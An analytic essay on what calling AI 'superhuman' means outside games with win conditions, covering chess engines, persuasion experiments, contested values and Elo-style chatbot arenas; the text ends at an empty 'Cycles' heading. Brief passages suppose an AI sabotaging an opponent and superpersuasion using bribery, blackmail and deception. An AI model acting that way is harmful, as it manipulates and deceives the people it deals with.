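# What "superhuman" can mean where nothing counts as winning

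## What "superhuman" means where there is a way to win

AI researchers call a system superhuman at a task when it performs that task better than people can. The word is clearest in board games. Hardly anyone disputes that programs overtook the best human players at checkers in the mid-1990s, at chess around the turn of the century and at Go in the 2010s, because the rules of each game determine who won. Forecasters, AI companies and regulators have since applied the word to persuasion, politics and art, which have no such rules. Whether it still means anything there depends on how much of its meaning came from the rules, which is easiest to see in chess.

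### What a win condition supplies

A win condition is a rule, fixed before play, that determines who did better from the result alone. A chess player wins by checkmate, by the opponent's resignation or on the clock, and all other games are draws. Each game ranks two performances or ties them, and many games together rank the players, whose Elo ratings express that ranking in numbers. Nobody has to judge the quality of the play, since an ugly win counts as much as a beautiful one. A beginner who knows the rules can check the result of a game between grandmasters.

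The beginner can still do so when both players are far stronger than any human. Between January and April 2026, two programs, Stockfish and Reckless, reached the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest for chess software. Stockfish won 59–41 over 100 games, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Grandmasters would probably have needed a third program to decide which of the two had played better, but the score is enough to rank them.

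Because the rules also fix what each piece can do, players can measure how much stronger a machine is than a human by removing some of the machine's pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has versions tuned for this kind of handicap. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that one of them, starting every game without a knight, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, by 14 to 2 in online blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, with slow games, prize money and precautions against cheating. The engine played without a rook against club players and masters, and in 31 games it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by the Stockfish engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz challenge in which the engine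 gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight, with $300 for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's top blitz players, succeeded with a total score of 20 to 14.

These figures depend heavily on the time limit. The project rates the rook-odds version about 600 points higher in blitz than in the slow Jerusalem games. So even in chess, "how far above humans" has a separate answer for each time limit, which anyone can check by playing games at that limit.

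Even a valid win condition can stop distinguishing between players near the top of the scale. Correspondence chess allows players to use engines and to think for days over a move, and its best players now almost never lose. In the 32nd world championship final, only one of 120 games was decisive, excluding a clerical error and one player's string of apparent forfeits, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). In the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, 126 games were draws and the only ten wins resulted from a competitor's sudden death, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). Ten players shared the title.

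Organisers have two ways round this. The engine championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced openings, so that somebody has a fair chance of winning. In many correspondence tournaments, about 98% of games end in draws, and players are trying a finer scoring rule, which Nickel (2025) introduced as a tiebreaker in *Not all draws are the same*. It splits the points for a draw 3 to 1 in favour of the side with more material. A reader objected at once that the side with less material sometimes has the better position. Chess players were arguing about what good play is as soon as the original rule could no longer separate them.

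### Grades of ability

Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, has a set of grades for comparing machines with people. Its page *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* illustrates most of them with the history of computer chess. Arbital also has two grades below the ones listed here, for machines weaker than their human operators.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses; better at some things, worse at others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
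| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally competent people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves the machine's play | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above the human level, or winning in ways that leave experts shocked | Go in 2017, where the first signs appeared |
| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Checkers in 2007 |

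Machines do not always reach these grades in order. A program can be strongly superhuman and still not efficient, if it has odd weak spots that a human master can see. Stockfish showed one in a game against Leela in April 2025. It rated its own position as practically a certain win, but Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress, a defensive set-up that the attacker's pieces cannot enter. *Man and machine* points out that human players readily recognise such a position. Stockfish failed to recognise it, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

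Correspondence chess gives better evidence about efficiency, since people play with engines and the results show whether the people add anything. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to beat opponents who had the same software. In one game, a published line and the engines of the time both favoured castling, which led to a drawn endgame, but he found a rook move that won. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that a human conceived and a computer then confirmed. Arbital's tentative date of 2016 therefore looks a little early. Neural-network engines have since removed most of this human advantage. Edwards thinks the main hope left to humans may be very long manoeuvring inside fixed pawn structures. His own example, from the world final he won, was a 119-move draw.

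Checkers shows that a program can be superhuman without being optimal. The program Chinook narrowly lost a title match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley fell ill during the 1994 rematch and died eight months later, so they never settled which of them was better. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, stressed that it was still not perfect. They proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw by working backwards from every position with ten or fewer pieces and forwards from the opening until the two searches met. A program that follows the proof cannot lose, but it may not always exploit an opponent's mistake, because the proof guarantees only a draw.

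An optimal program plays its game as well as possible, but it is superhuman only if it plays better than the best people. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw, and most people can learn it in an afternoon, so a program that plays it perfectly is optimal but not superhuman. A machine can be superhuman only at tasks where it is possible to do better than the best humans. Chess and checkers are such tasks, but whether social skills are is a much harder question.

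*Superintelligent*, a companion entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a shorter scale. It calls a machine weakly superhuman if it beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and strongly superhuman if it beats all humans by a significant margin. Arbital's longer scale compares a machine with its programmers or operators, so the same program can rank differently on the two scales. A win condition compares two players only while both keep to the allowed moves. Yudkowsky notes that even a superintelligence could not win the abstract game of tic-tac-toe, though in a real match that it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the other player.

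Every grade in the table depends on the win condition. "Always wins" refers to it explicitly. "Efficient" depends on it because someone has to be able to tell whether a piece of human advice improved the result, and "optimal" requires a best possible result to exist.

### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Two papers from 1973 describe activities that have no win condition. Simon (1973), a founder of AI research, listed six marks of a well-structured problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical process for applying it. The others require that the solver can represent the start, the goal and every state in between; the possible moves; all the relevant knowledge; and, where the problem involves the outside world, the real effects of acting on it. All of this must take only a practical amount of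 computation. A problem that fails any of these requirements is ill structured, though Simon thought the boundary between the two kinds was too vague to formalise.

Simon did not consider even chess clearly well structured. A best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it, so players and programs rely on approximate evaluations and revise them as the game goes on. He concluded that chess is well structured in the small, over a single move, and ill structured in the large, over a whole game. Chess still differs from art, because Simon's list covers two difficulties, finding a good solution and recognising one, and chess has only the first. The second is what matters for the meaning of "superhuman", and a win in chess is very easy to recognise.

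Simon's example of designing a house is hard in both ways, because the architect starts with no definite test for a proposed design and no complete list of the materials, structures or methods it might use. The client supplies a budget and a few needs, and the architect adds most of the other constraints along the way. Simon remarks that clients of distinguished architects have even less say. He found the same pattern in Walter Reitman's study of a composer writing a fugue, where the main constraint at the outset was that the result should be a fugue. Part of the skill in such work is deciding what it should achieve. Two architects with the same brief may end up solving different problems, and comparing their houses is then unlike comparing two players' results at the same game.

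Simon argued, optimistically, that AI could handle ill-structured work without any fundamentally new kind of problem-solving process. He may be right, but even if a machine designed better houses than any living architect, there would still be no mechanical test to prove it.

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the planning theorists Rittel and Webber (1973) called the problems of social policy "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as forcing checkmate in five moves. A wicked problem has no rule for when it is solved, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. People can judge its answers better or worse, but not true or false. Planners also cannot retry without consequences: a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then undo its effects, whereas Stockfish and Reckless could play a hundred games without affecting anybody. The lack of retries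 makes planning harder, and it also makes performance harder to measure, since a reliable ranking usually takes many trials under similar conditions.

In Simon's account, the test is missing at the start and the solver fills it in gradually. Rittel and Webber thought that for social problems it stays missing, because a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. More information or computing power will not supply a test if the people affected want different things. Rittel and Webber wrote that talk of optimal solutions makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". An analyst who imposes them can get a definite answer, but to a question the analyst has chosen.

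### Persuasion, politics and art

An ill-structured domain is a field with no agreed goal, no complete list of moves and no agreed test of success. Persuasion, politics and art are all ill-structured, though some are closer to chess than others.

Persuasion is the closest to a game. A researcher can count its local outcomes, such as a signature, a donation, or a shift on an attitude scale compared with people who heard no argument. Choosing one of these outcomes in advance and fixing the audience and the time allowed gives something very like a win condition for that one setting. But persuaders want many different things. A message that changes opinions today may have no effect a month later, or may raise money from supporters while putting off everyone else, and counting outcomes doesn't determine which of them should matter.

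Politics has one excellent win condition, the election, in which officials count votes by rules set beforehand. But politicians also want to pass laws, hold a party together, keep the peace or change what the public will accept, and these goals compete with winning office and with one another. Somebody who loses every election but sees rivals adopt the whole programme has failed to win office but succeeded in changing policy. Rittel and Webber described problems of this kind, and disagreement about goals is a large part of politics.

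In art, people may share a goal but dispute the standard for meeting it. Two critics can agree that a novelist should write a good novel but disagree about whether a particular novel is good. Artists also develop the standard as they work, as Simon's architect does, so a new work can change what people later count as good, whereas a chess player can't change what counts as checkmate.

A claim of superhuman ability in any of these fields therefore needs a substitute for the missing rule. Researchers have mostly asked people which of two performances they prefer and fitted ratings to the answers, asked experts to score the work independently, or counted a performance's effects. The first two methods need human judges, which chess does not, and people may not be able to rank work that is better than anything they could produce. Counting effects avoids the need for a judge but measures only one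 chosen consequence of the activity. Working out how much of the chess meaning of "superhuman" each method preserves takes both logic and experiments.

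## What has to be specified before the claim can be true or false

"This AI is superhuman at persuasion" is shorthand for a longer claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, philosophers often treat a comparison as having three parts: A is compared with B with respect to V, where V is the consideration that matters. Two careers may be impossible to rank by the sense of purpose they bring but easy to rank by financial stability, and some philosophers think "better" makes no sense without a V. A claim of superhuman ability needs all three parts and several further details. The rules of chess supply most of them, so chess players seldom have to state them.

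### The blanks

The claim needs at least six things specified: the task, the measure of success, the humans the machine is compared with, the resources and time each side gets, the conditions, and the margin by which the machine must win. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) specified all six in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with human persuaders. The middle column below gives their choices for one contest, against elite debaters who had practised with the AI that had already beaten them. The right-hand column gives other things a speaker might mean.

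| Blank | In the experiment | Something else the claim could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Win a stranger over to a position on UK policy in a text chat | Close a sale; talk a friend round; argue face to face |
| Measure | Change in agreement on a 0–100 scale straight after the chat, against a control group | Change in agreement months later; donations; votes |
| Comparison class | 43 elite debaters | Average people; the best salesperson alive; a campaign team |
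| Resources and time | Two to ten exchanges, with the AI writing at its own length and speed | The same length and speed for both sides |
| Conditions | Listeners do not know whether their partner is human | Listeners know it is an AI; the persuader reads their old posts first; bribes and threats count |
| Margin | A lead too large to be chance | A lead of 20 points; success with anyone on any subject |

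Whether the AI was superhuman or about level with the debaters depended on the length and speed allowed for its replies. At its own length and speed, it shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 59 words and took nearly two minutes. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

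Which contest matters depends on why someone is asking. A government worried about automated text campaigns should look at the AI running at full speed, since a campaign would have no reason to slow its software down. Someone who wants to know whether the AI argues better per word should look at the slowed version. This choice doesn't arise in chess because the players agree on a time limit before the game.

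People also argue because they assume different margins and conditions. Some sceptics dismiss "superpersuasion" because they take it to mean the power to convince anybody of anything, while some believers count bribery, blackmail and deception among the methods. These groups can argue about superpersuasion even when they agree on the facts.

Two of the blanks, strength and effort, are easy to confuse. Strength is a machine's position relative to humans, and effort is what its performance costs. CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its test and worse than the fourth. Since very few people are radiologists, it was also ahead of about 99% of humanity. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles by attempting each one 1,024 times. This cost roughly $3,000 a puzzle, while a person could solve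 one for about $5. A high position on one scale implies nothing about the other, and the stronger system is not always the more alarming one. For example, a swindler with ten thousand targets would probably choose a cheap system of ordinary skill over a brilliant one that cost $3,000 a conversation.

### Better than which humans?

People who agree to compare an AI with "the best humans" may still have different opponents in mind.

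The usual human benchmark is the best living individual. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of persuasiveness for 275 people, some of whom they measured both before and after coaching. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. This is strong evidence about debaters and online workers, but persuasion has no world rankings to identify the best persuader, and the researchers accept that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

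A second possible opponent is the best team with tools, such as the correspondence chess player with many engines. The AI's advantage in the experiment was speed, but the debaters it faced worked alone and could not paste in text. A campaign office with researchers and prepared answers could reply much faster. If the team's tools include the AI itself, the team can do worse than the AI only by using it badly. The question is then whether people add anything to the AI, which is Arbital's test for an "efficient" program.

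Another possible comparison is with the best human in history. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an estimated rating of about 2850, close to that of the best players today. It beat the best player of its time, but might not have beaten everyone who came later. Past chess players at least left complete records of their games, whereas the text of a famous orator's speech doesn't show how far it moved listeners compared with people who never heard it.

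The hardest standard to beat is the best human for each case. Suppose Ann can shift one listener by 20 points and a second listener by nothing, while Ben can do the reverse. Each averages 10. An AI that shifts both listeners by 15 beats either of them alone, but it loses to a team that sends Ann to the first listener and Ben to the second. In general, choosing the best human for each listener produces an average effect that is never lower than the best single human's average, and is usually higher.

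That gap matters in persuasion because the best person to change somebody's mind may be a sister or an old friend. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with strangers, and they caution that its advantage may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts. The gap also supports an argument that superpersuasion is possible. Most people are susceptible to some salesman, preacher or politician, so a machine that could play all those parts would outdo each of them overall, even though it would only match the best human in each case.

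### Average performance and the worst case

Suppose a machine wins 95% of its games against a field in which the best human wins 90%. The machine is better on average, but if its losses cluster in one type of position instead of occurring at random, an opponent can exploit them by learning to reach that position and win reliably. Human players have beaten Go programs far above their own level with odd strategies that would not have fooled another human. Stockfish's misjudged fortress is the kind of weakness that a well-prepared opponent would aim for.

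A player's average performance is its mean result against the opponents it happens to meet, while its worst-case performance is its lowest result against anything an opponent could do. A player can be strong on one measure and weak on the other. For example, a program that only followed the checkers proof would never lose, but it might win fewer games against club players than a good human who sets traps.

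The persuasion results are averages from conversations in which nobody tried to defeat the AI or argued the other side. A rival who could challenge the AI's figures might reduce its lead a good deal, or might make no difference. A regulator may also care about the listeners whom the AI influences most, and a few very large effects can be impossible to see in an average.

### Several criteria at once

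So far the measure has been a single number, but novels and governments are judged on many criteria, and one performance may be better than another on some and worse on others. A performance dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that whatever dominates is better overall.

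The philosopher Ruth Chang has challenged even this principle. A murder-mystery epilogue might give *Pride and Prejudice* more literary merit of one kind and still make it a worse novel, because it would spoil the book's balance. Hedden and Muñoz reply that balance should then be one of the criteria, so the longer book scores worse on it and does not dominate. Their reply keeps the principle intact but makes it harder to use, because a claim of dominance depends on having the right list of criteria. An ill-structured domain has no complete list, so a critic who dislikes a machine's novel can usually name another quality that it lacks.

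Dominance also gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. If two equally good performers had independent scores on *n* criteria, with no ties, one would dominate the other with probability 2^(1−*n*). That is one chance in four with three criteria and one in 512 with ten. In practice, performers who score well on one criterion tend to score well on others, so dominance is more common than this, but a long list of criteria still makes it rare.

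Take an AI novelist that scores 9 for prose, 8 for plot and 4 for originality, while the best human scores 7, 7 and 8. Neither dominates. To pick a winner, a judge has to weight the criteria. Let *w* be the weight on originality, and divide the rest equally between prose and plot:

- AI: 8.5(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 8.5 − 4.5*w*
- Human: 7(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 7 + *w*

The AI scores higher when 8.5 − 4.5*w* is greater than 7 + *w*, which happens when originality's weight, *w*, is below 3/11, or about 27%. If all three criteria count equally, the human scores higher, by 7.33 to 7.00. Two critics who give originality weights of 20% and 40% can accept every score and still disagree about who is the better novelist.

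The sum also assumes that the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. Suppose readers can say only which of two novels is more original. The scores of 4 and 8 then record only an order, and 6 and 8 would record it equally well. But replacing the 4 with a 6 raises the threshold from 27% to 43%, and with equal weights the AI now wins by 7.67 to 7.33, even though no reader has changed their mind.

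A weighted sum therefore needs scales on which equal steps represent equal amounts, and an exchange rate between a point of prose and a point of originality. Hedden and Muñoz describe a rule that adds the square roots of the scores, so that extra points count for less where a performer is already strong. This rule also requires each scale to have a true zero. With the weights above, it would put the threshold at about 24%. Dominance needs only a ranking on each criterion, so it still works when the scores are rough.

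### Gallie's championship

Some philosophers think that, for certain concepts, people will never agree on the weights. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship in a game like skittles. Every team bowls at the same objects, but one relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Nobody keeps score, there are no official judges, and the season never ends. The champions are simply the team that plays best, and each team's supporters believe that theirs does. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everybody may admit that it is the "effective" champion, but its rivals' supporters still think their own teams play better and keep trying to convert people.

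Gallie argued that people dispute what counts as art or democracy because they use both words to praise an achievement with several parts, which they rank differently. For some people democracy is mainly the power of a majority to remove its government. Others put equal access to office first, or the continuous participation of citizens. Art critics have variously stressed the work itself, the audience's response, the artist's aims and the tradition. What counts as an achievement can also change unpredictably with circumstances, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie added two conditions to separate such disputed concepts from merely confused ones. All sides must trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as an admired early team, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain the exemplar's achievement.

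On this account, no general principle determines which team has played best. An AI novelist could become the effective champion, with more readers than any human, while a large group of critics denied that it wrote the best novels. Gallie thought such disputes were genuine rather than confused, because an argument can have force even for people it fails to convert. A fine display by the speed team may win over wavering supporters of another team and persuade the loyal ones that their team has to improve.

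The most common objection is that contested concepts are really several concepts under one name. Ruben (2010), in *W.B. Gallie and Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains that if two people mean different things by "democracy", they can separate the meanings and stop arguing, and if the word is merely vague, they can make it more precise. John Gray and Ernest Gellner doubted that anyone could tell a contested concept from a confused one. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, answers them by appealing to the exemplar, the shared original that each side claims to follow. For example, the Christian left and the Christian right cannot settle their dispute by taking new names, because each claims to be the true heir of Jesus and the Bible.

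Evnine's answer works well for religions but less well for art, where Gallie admitted that there are many independent traditions, and it hardly applies to persuasion. Two people who disagree about whether an AI is the best persuader are not usually arguing over who inherits a tradition. One may mean immediate changes of opinion and the other lasting ones, and they may no longer disagree once they say so.

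Critics also ask why anyone would enter a contest that nobody can win. Pennanen reports this objection in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts* and notes that Gallie allowed for temporary agreement on practical grounds. Gallie's wavering supporter is another partial answer, since a side can gain ground for good reasons without winning outright. Harris argues in *The incoherence of essentially contested concepts* that Gallie's requirements defeat themselves, because they either leave no lasting disagreement, provide enough common ground to end it, or force participants to hold contradictory positions. The point about common ground has some force, because supporters who accept the same exemplar agree on a good deal. But the critics of the two novelists agree on all the criteria and scores, and they still have no winner.

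Väyrynen's *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* offers a less dramatic explanation. Many ordinary words, including some that are not used to praise or blame, combine several dimensions without fixing their weights. If one day brings long, mild pain and another brings short bursts of severe pain, which day was more painful depends on how much weight duration gets relative to intensity. People often settle such disputes by agreeing on a standard for the purpose at hand, as a hospital short of pain relief might have to. This explains the novelists' case without assuming that the dispute must be endless.

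### Whether a contested standard makes the claim meaningless

"Superhuman at art" can mean something even if people dispute the standard for good art, and Gallie did not conclude otherwise. If the AI novelist raised its originality score from 4 to 9, it would beat the human under every possible weighting. Critics who disagreed about the weights would still have to agree on the winner, unless one of them added a criterion.

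Critics can often agree on a winner even without dominance. If every critic gave originality between 10% and 25% of the weight, the original AI, with its score of 4, would win by every critic's standard, and if they all gave it more than 30%, the human would. The verdict depends on the choice of critic only when their weights fall on both sides of 27%.

A speaker can also name the standard. "This system raised more money per conversation than professional fundraisers did" is true or false whatever anyone thinks persuasion is for. Problems start when people repeat the claim without the measure and call the system "superhuman at persuasion". Even when the standard is stated, others may reject it, as Rittel and Webber warned about planning. Unlike a beaten chess player, a novelist who loses on prose and plot can object that those were the wrong tests.

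The sceptic is right about the remaining claims, which name no standard even though reasonable standards give different answers. Such a claim is not yet true or false, but it may become so once someone specifies a standard.

### Missing facts and missing measurements

A claim can also have a definite answer that nobody can find. One way to distinguish such a claim from one with no definite answer is to imagine having all the relevant information. If no standard fixed the weights, a critic who knew every score for the two novelists and every reader's reaction to their books would still be unable to say which novelist was better.

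By contrast, the unfinished 1994 match between Tinsley and Chinook would have had a result if Tinsley had stayed healthy. Comparing an AI with the best human for each single case raises the same problem on a larger scale. Either the AI or the listener's sister would have shifted her opinion further, but researchers can't test both on the same listener without the first conversation affecting the second. They can compare group averages, but these don't identify the best persuader for any one person. Judges who can't recognise work better than their own would create a similar problem, since a difference in quality might exist that no panel could detect.

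Philosophers disagree about which of these descriptions fits hard comparisons of value. In an example from Derek Parfit, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. Neither the first poet nor the novelist seems worse than the other. The second poet is slightly better than the first, yet does not seem better than the novelist. If the first poet and the novelist were exactly equal, that small improvement should break the tie, so apparently they are not equal either.

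Some philosophers infer that no ranking exists. Chang thinks the two writers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think "better" is too vague to settle the comparison. Still others hold that one writer is better, or that the two are equal, but that people don't know enough to tell. A more perceptive judge could discover the answer only if this last view is right.

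The claim that a machine would govern a country better than any living politician specifies neither the goals, which people disagree about, nor a way to compare the machine with the politicians, since no country can go through the same five years twice.

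## Elo ratings: ability as the chance of being preferred

Stories and chatbot answers are easier to compare than governments, because people can read two of them side by side and say which they prefer. Researchers can treat each choice as the result of a game and calculate ratings from many choices, as chess organisations do from chess games. This gives "better" a numerical meaning without a win condition. That meaning depends on the method of calculation and on who makes the choices.

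### How the rating works

Arpad Elo devised his system for chess. It gives each player a single number and uses the gap between two numbers to predict a score, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. If the first player's rating is *D* points higher than the second's, then:

- First player's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. Each extra 400 rating points multiplies the odds by ten, so the side with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 10 of every 11 available points.

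An engine rated 3700 is 863 points above a grandmaster rated 2837, who is close to the level of the best human players. Since 10^(−863/400) is about 0.007 and 1/1.007 is about 0.993, the formula predicts that the engine will score 99.3%. In a match of 500 games, that could mean seven draws and no losses.

After each game, both ratings change according to how surprising the result was:

- New rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score)

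The constant *K* controls how much ratings change after each game. With *K* = 10, the engine gains only 0.07 points for beating the grandmaster. A draw raises the grandmaster's rating by about 4.9 points and lowers the engine's by the same amount.

Elo's prediction has the same form as a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, each competitor has a fixed strength. If two competitors have strengths *a* and *b*, then:

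- Chance that the first wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

One unit of strength equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A statistician estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the whole record of results most probable. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to everybody changes no prediction.

The model can also rank competitors who have never met. If A wins three-quarters of its games against B, and B wins three-quarters of its games against C, each gap is 191 points. The gap between A and C is then 382 points, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. This prediction assumes more than transitivity, because if A in fact beat C 80% of the time, the three would still have a clear order, but the model would be wrong about the size of the gap.

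Elo's game-by-game updates suit chess players, whose strength changes over the years, better than they suit a finished AI model. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that Elo scores change when the same results are processed in a different order, but scores fitted to all the results at once do not. Public rankings of chatbots now generally use the Bradley-Terry method and convert the strengths it estimates to an Elo-like scale.

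### When a voter decides the result

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is the best-known of these rankings. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed AI models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can vote as often as they like, but a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor casts it before learning the models' names.

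An Arena result is a visitor's opinion, unlike a chess result, which doesn't depend on who is watching. The rating therefore measures how often these visitors prefer a model's answers on these prompts. A different mix of visitors can reverse the ranking of two models even if neither model changes. Suppose novices prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and experts prefer A 30% of the time. If half the voters are novices, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by 35 points. If 30% are novices, A wins 45% and trails by 35 points.

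By 22 November 2026, visitors had cast more than 9.2 million votes on 427 models, according to the text leaderboard of Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model. A seven-point lead means visitors would choose the leader over the second model about 51 times in 100, with ties counting as half. The top ten models were within about 26 points of one another, so visitors would choose the tenth over the first about 46 times in 100.

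Gaps this small are often within the margin of error. In early September, the top two models were rated 1,507 ± 5 and 1,505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site treats such models as tied and advises readers not to compare scores across Arena's different lists. On Arena's list for software prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon led by a single point in November, with a rating of 1,549. The higher number doesn't mean that it was better at software than at general conversation. However, its smaller lead suggests that the choice of prompts affects how far ahead it looks.

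Arena's ranking includes people only as voters, not as competitors. The rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) admit only AI models that are available to the public or soon will be. The Bradley-Terry model can compare two competitors only if a chain of results connects them, so Arena can show that one model is ahead of another but not that either is superhuman. Chess has such a chain because people and engines have played each other, but grandmasters now rarely face the best engines without a handicap, so the prediction of 99.3% is partly an extrapolation.

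An arena could enter people under code names and let them write some of the answers. The organisers would have to decide how long each person gets, and whether the AI must write at human length and speed. That choice determined whether there was a clear lead in the contest between AI and elite debaters.

### What else the votes record

Arena's votes include many draws, which mean something different from draws in chess. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of arena votes, in which 30–40% of the results were draws. Rating systems normally treat a draw as evidence that two competitors are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Ignoring draws in the updates made the ratings slightly better at predicting later results, by a relative 1–3%, even though those results included draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest prompts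 and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while closeness in rating had little effect on how likely they were.

An arena full of easy questions can therefore hide a large difference in ability. Suppose voters prefer A to B 75% of the time on hard prompts, a gap of 191 Elo points. If half of all prompts are so easy that every vote on them is a tie, A's overall score falls to 62.5% and its lead to 89 points.

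Voters also respond to presentation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, cite earlier evidence that bold text, bullet points and emojis affect people's choices. Their own arena asks researchers to compare answers to questions about scientific literature, and it strips the formatting from every answer first. Arena uses a statistical correction instead. It adds features such as length to the Bradley-Terry model:

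- Chance that the first answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* + *cz*)))

Here *z* is how much longer the first answer is than the second, and *c*, estimated from the votes, is how strongly voters favour longer answers. Because *c* accounts for the effect of length, *a* and *b* estimate which model voters would prefer if both wrote answers of the same length.

Correcting Elo ratings for length and formatting may not make them fairer. Bullet points don't make an answer more accurate, but knowing how much to write is part of explaining something well, and writing more and faster may be most of what makes a machine persuasive. Correcting for length gives a better estimate of accuracy but leaves out part of the ability to explain or persuade.

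Developers can also raise a model's score by choosing what to submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of two million Arena contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Each version's score depends partly on luck, so the highest of several scores will on average be higher than the score of a version picked at random.

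The researchers tested this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so chance could easily account for the first gap, and a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from that chance variation. The researchers also simulated the benefit, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. The live test is better evidence, though it involved only two pairs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena.

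Under Arena's April 2026 rules, developers may still test several versions in private. If they then release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. New votes should remove the part of the score that came from luck, but not a real advantage from choosing the version that suits Arena's visitors best. That version may not be the best for other people.

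Training on arena data can have a similar effect, making a model much better at winning Arena votes but not much better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts that resemble Arena's. When the share of arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit for other tasks was limited.

 

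*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from problems like these that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users with typical questions. This goes a little too far, since a visitor who knows the subject can vote for the correct answer. A high rating also wouldn't show that a model was superhuman at persuasion, because visitors report which answer they like, not whether it changed their minds.

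### Precise ratings from voters who disagree

A rating can be precise even when voters are almost evenly split. If 55% of a million voters prefer A to B, A's lead of 35 Elo points has a tiny margin of error, even though nearly half the voters prefer B.

Agreement on single arena votes seems to be low. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. AI judges scored between about 0.1 and 0.2 against the original voters, and the team scored only 0.2 when it judged 200 prompts by hand. Some of the disagreement may arise because the original voters wrote the prompts and knew what kind of answer would help. AI judges also have difficulty matching specialist voters. In SciArena, where the voters are researchers, the best AI judge matched their choices 65.1% of the time, compared with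 about half for guessing.

Liu and colleagues propose scoring voters as well as models. A voter with a high score tends to agree with the overall ranking, and a voter with a negative score tends to vote against it. An arena can then give less weight to low-scoring voters or exclude them, which helps against people who click at random. But in Gallie's imaginary championship, the same method would classify loyal supporters of a minority team as unreliable judges. The ranking would become more stable because the votes of people who dispute the standard would count for less or be excluded.

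### Cycles

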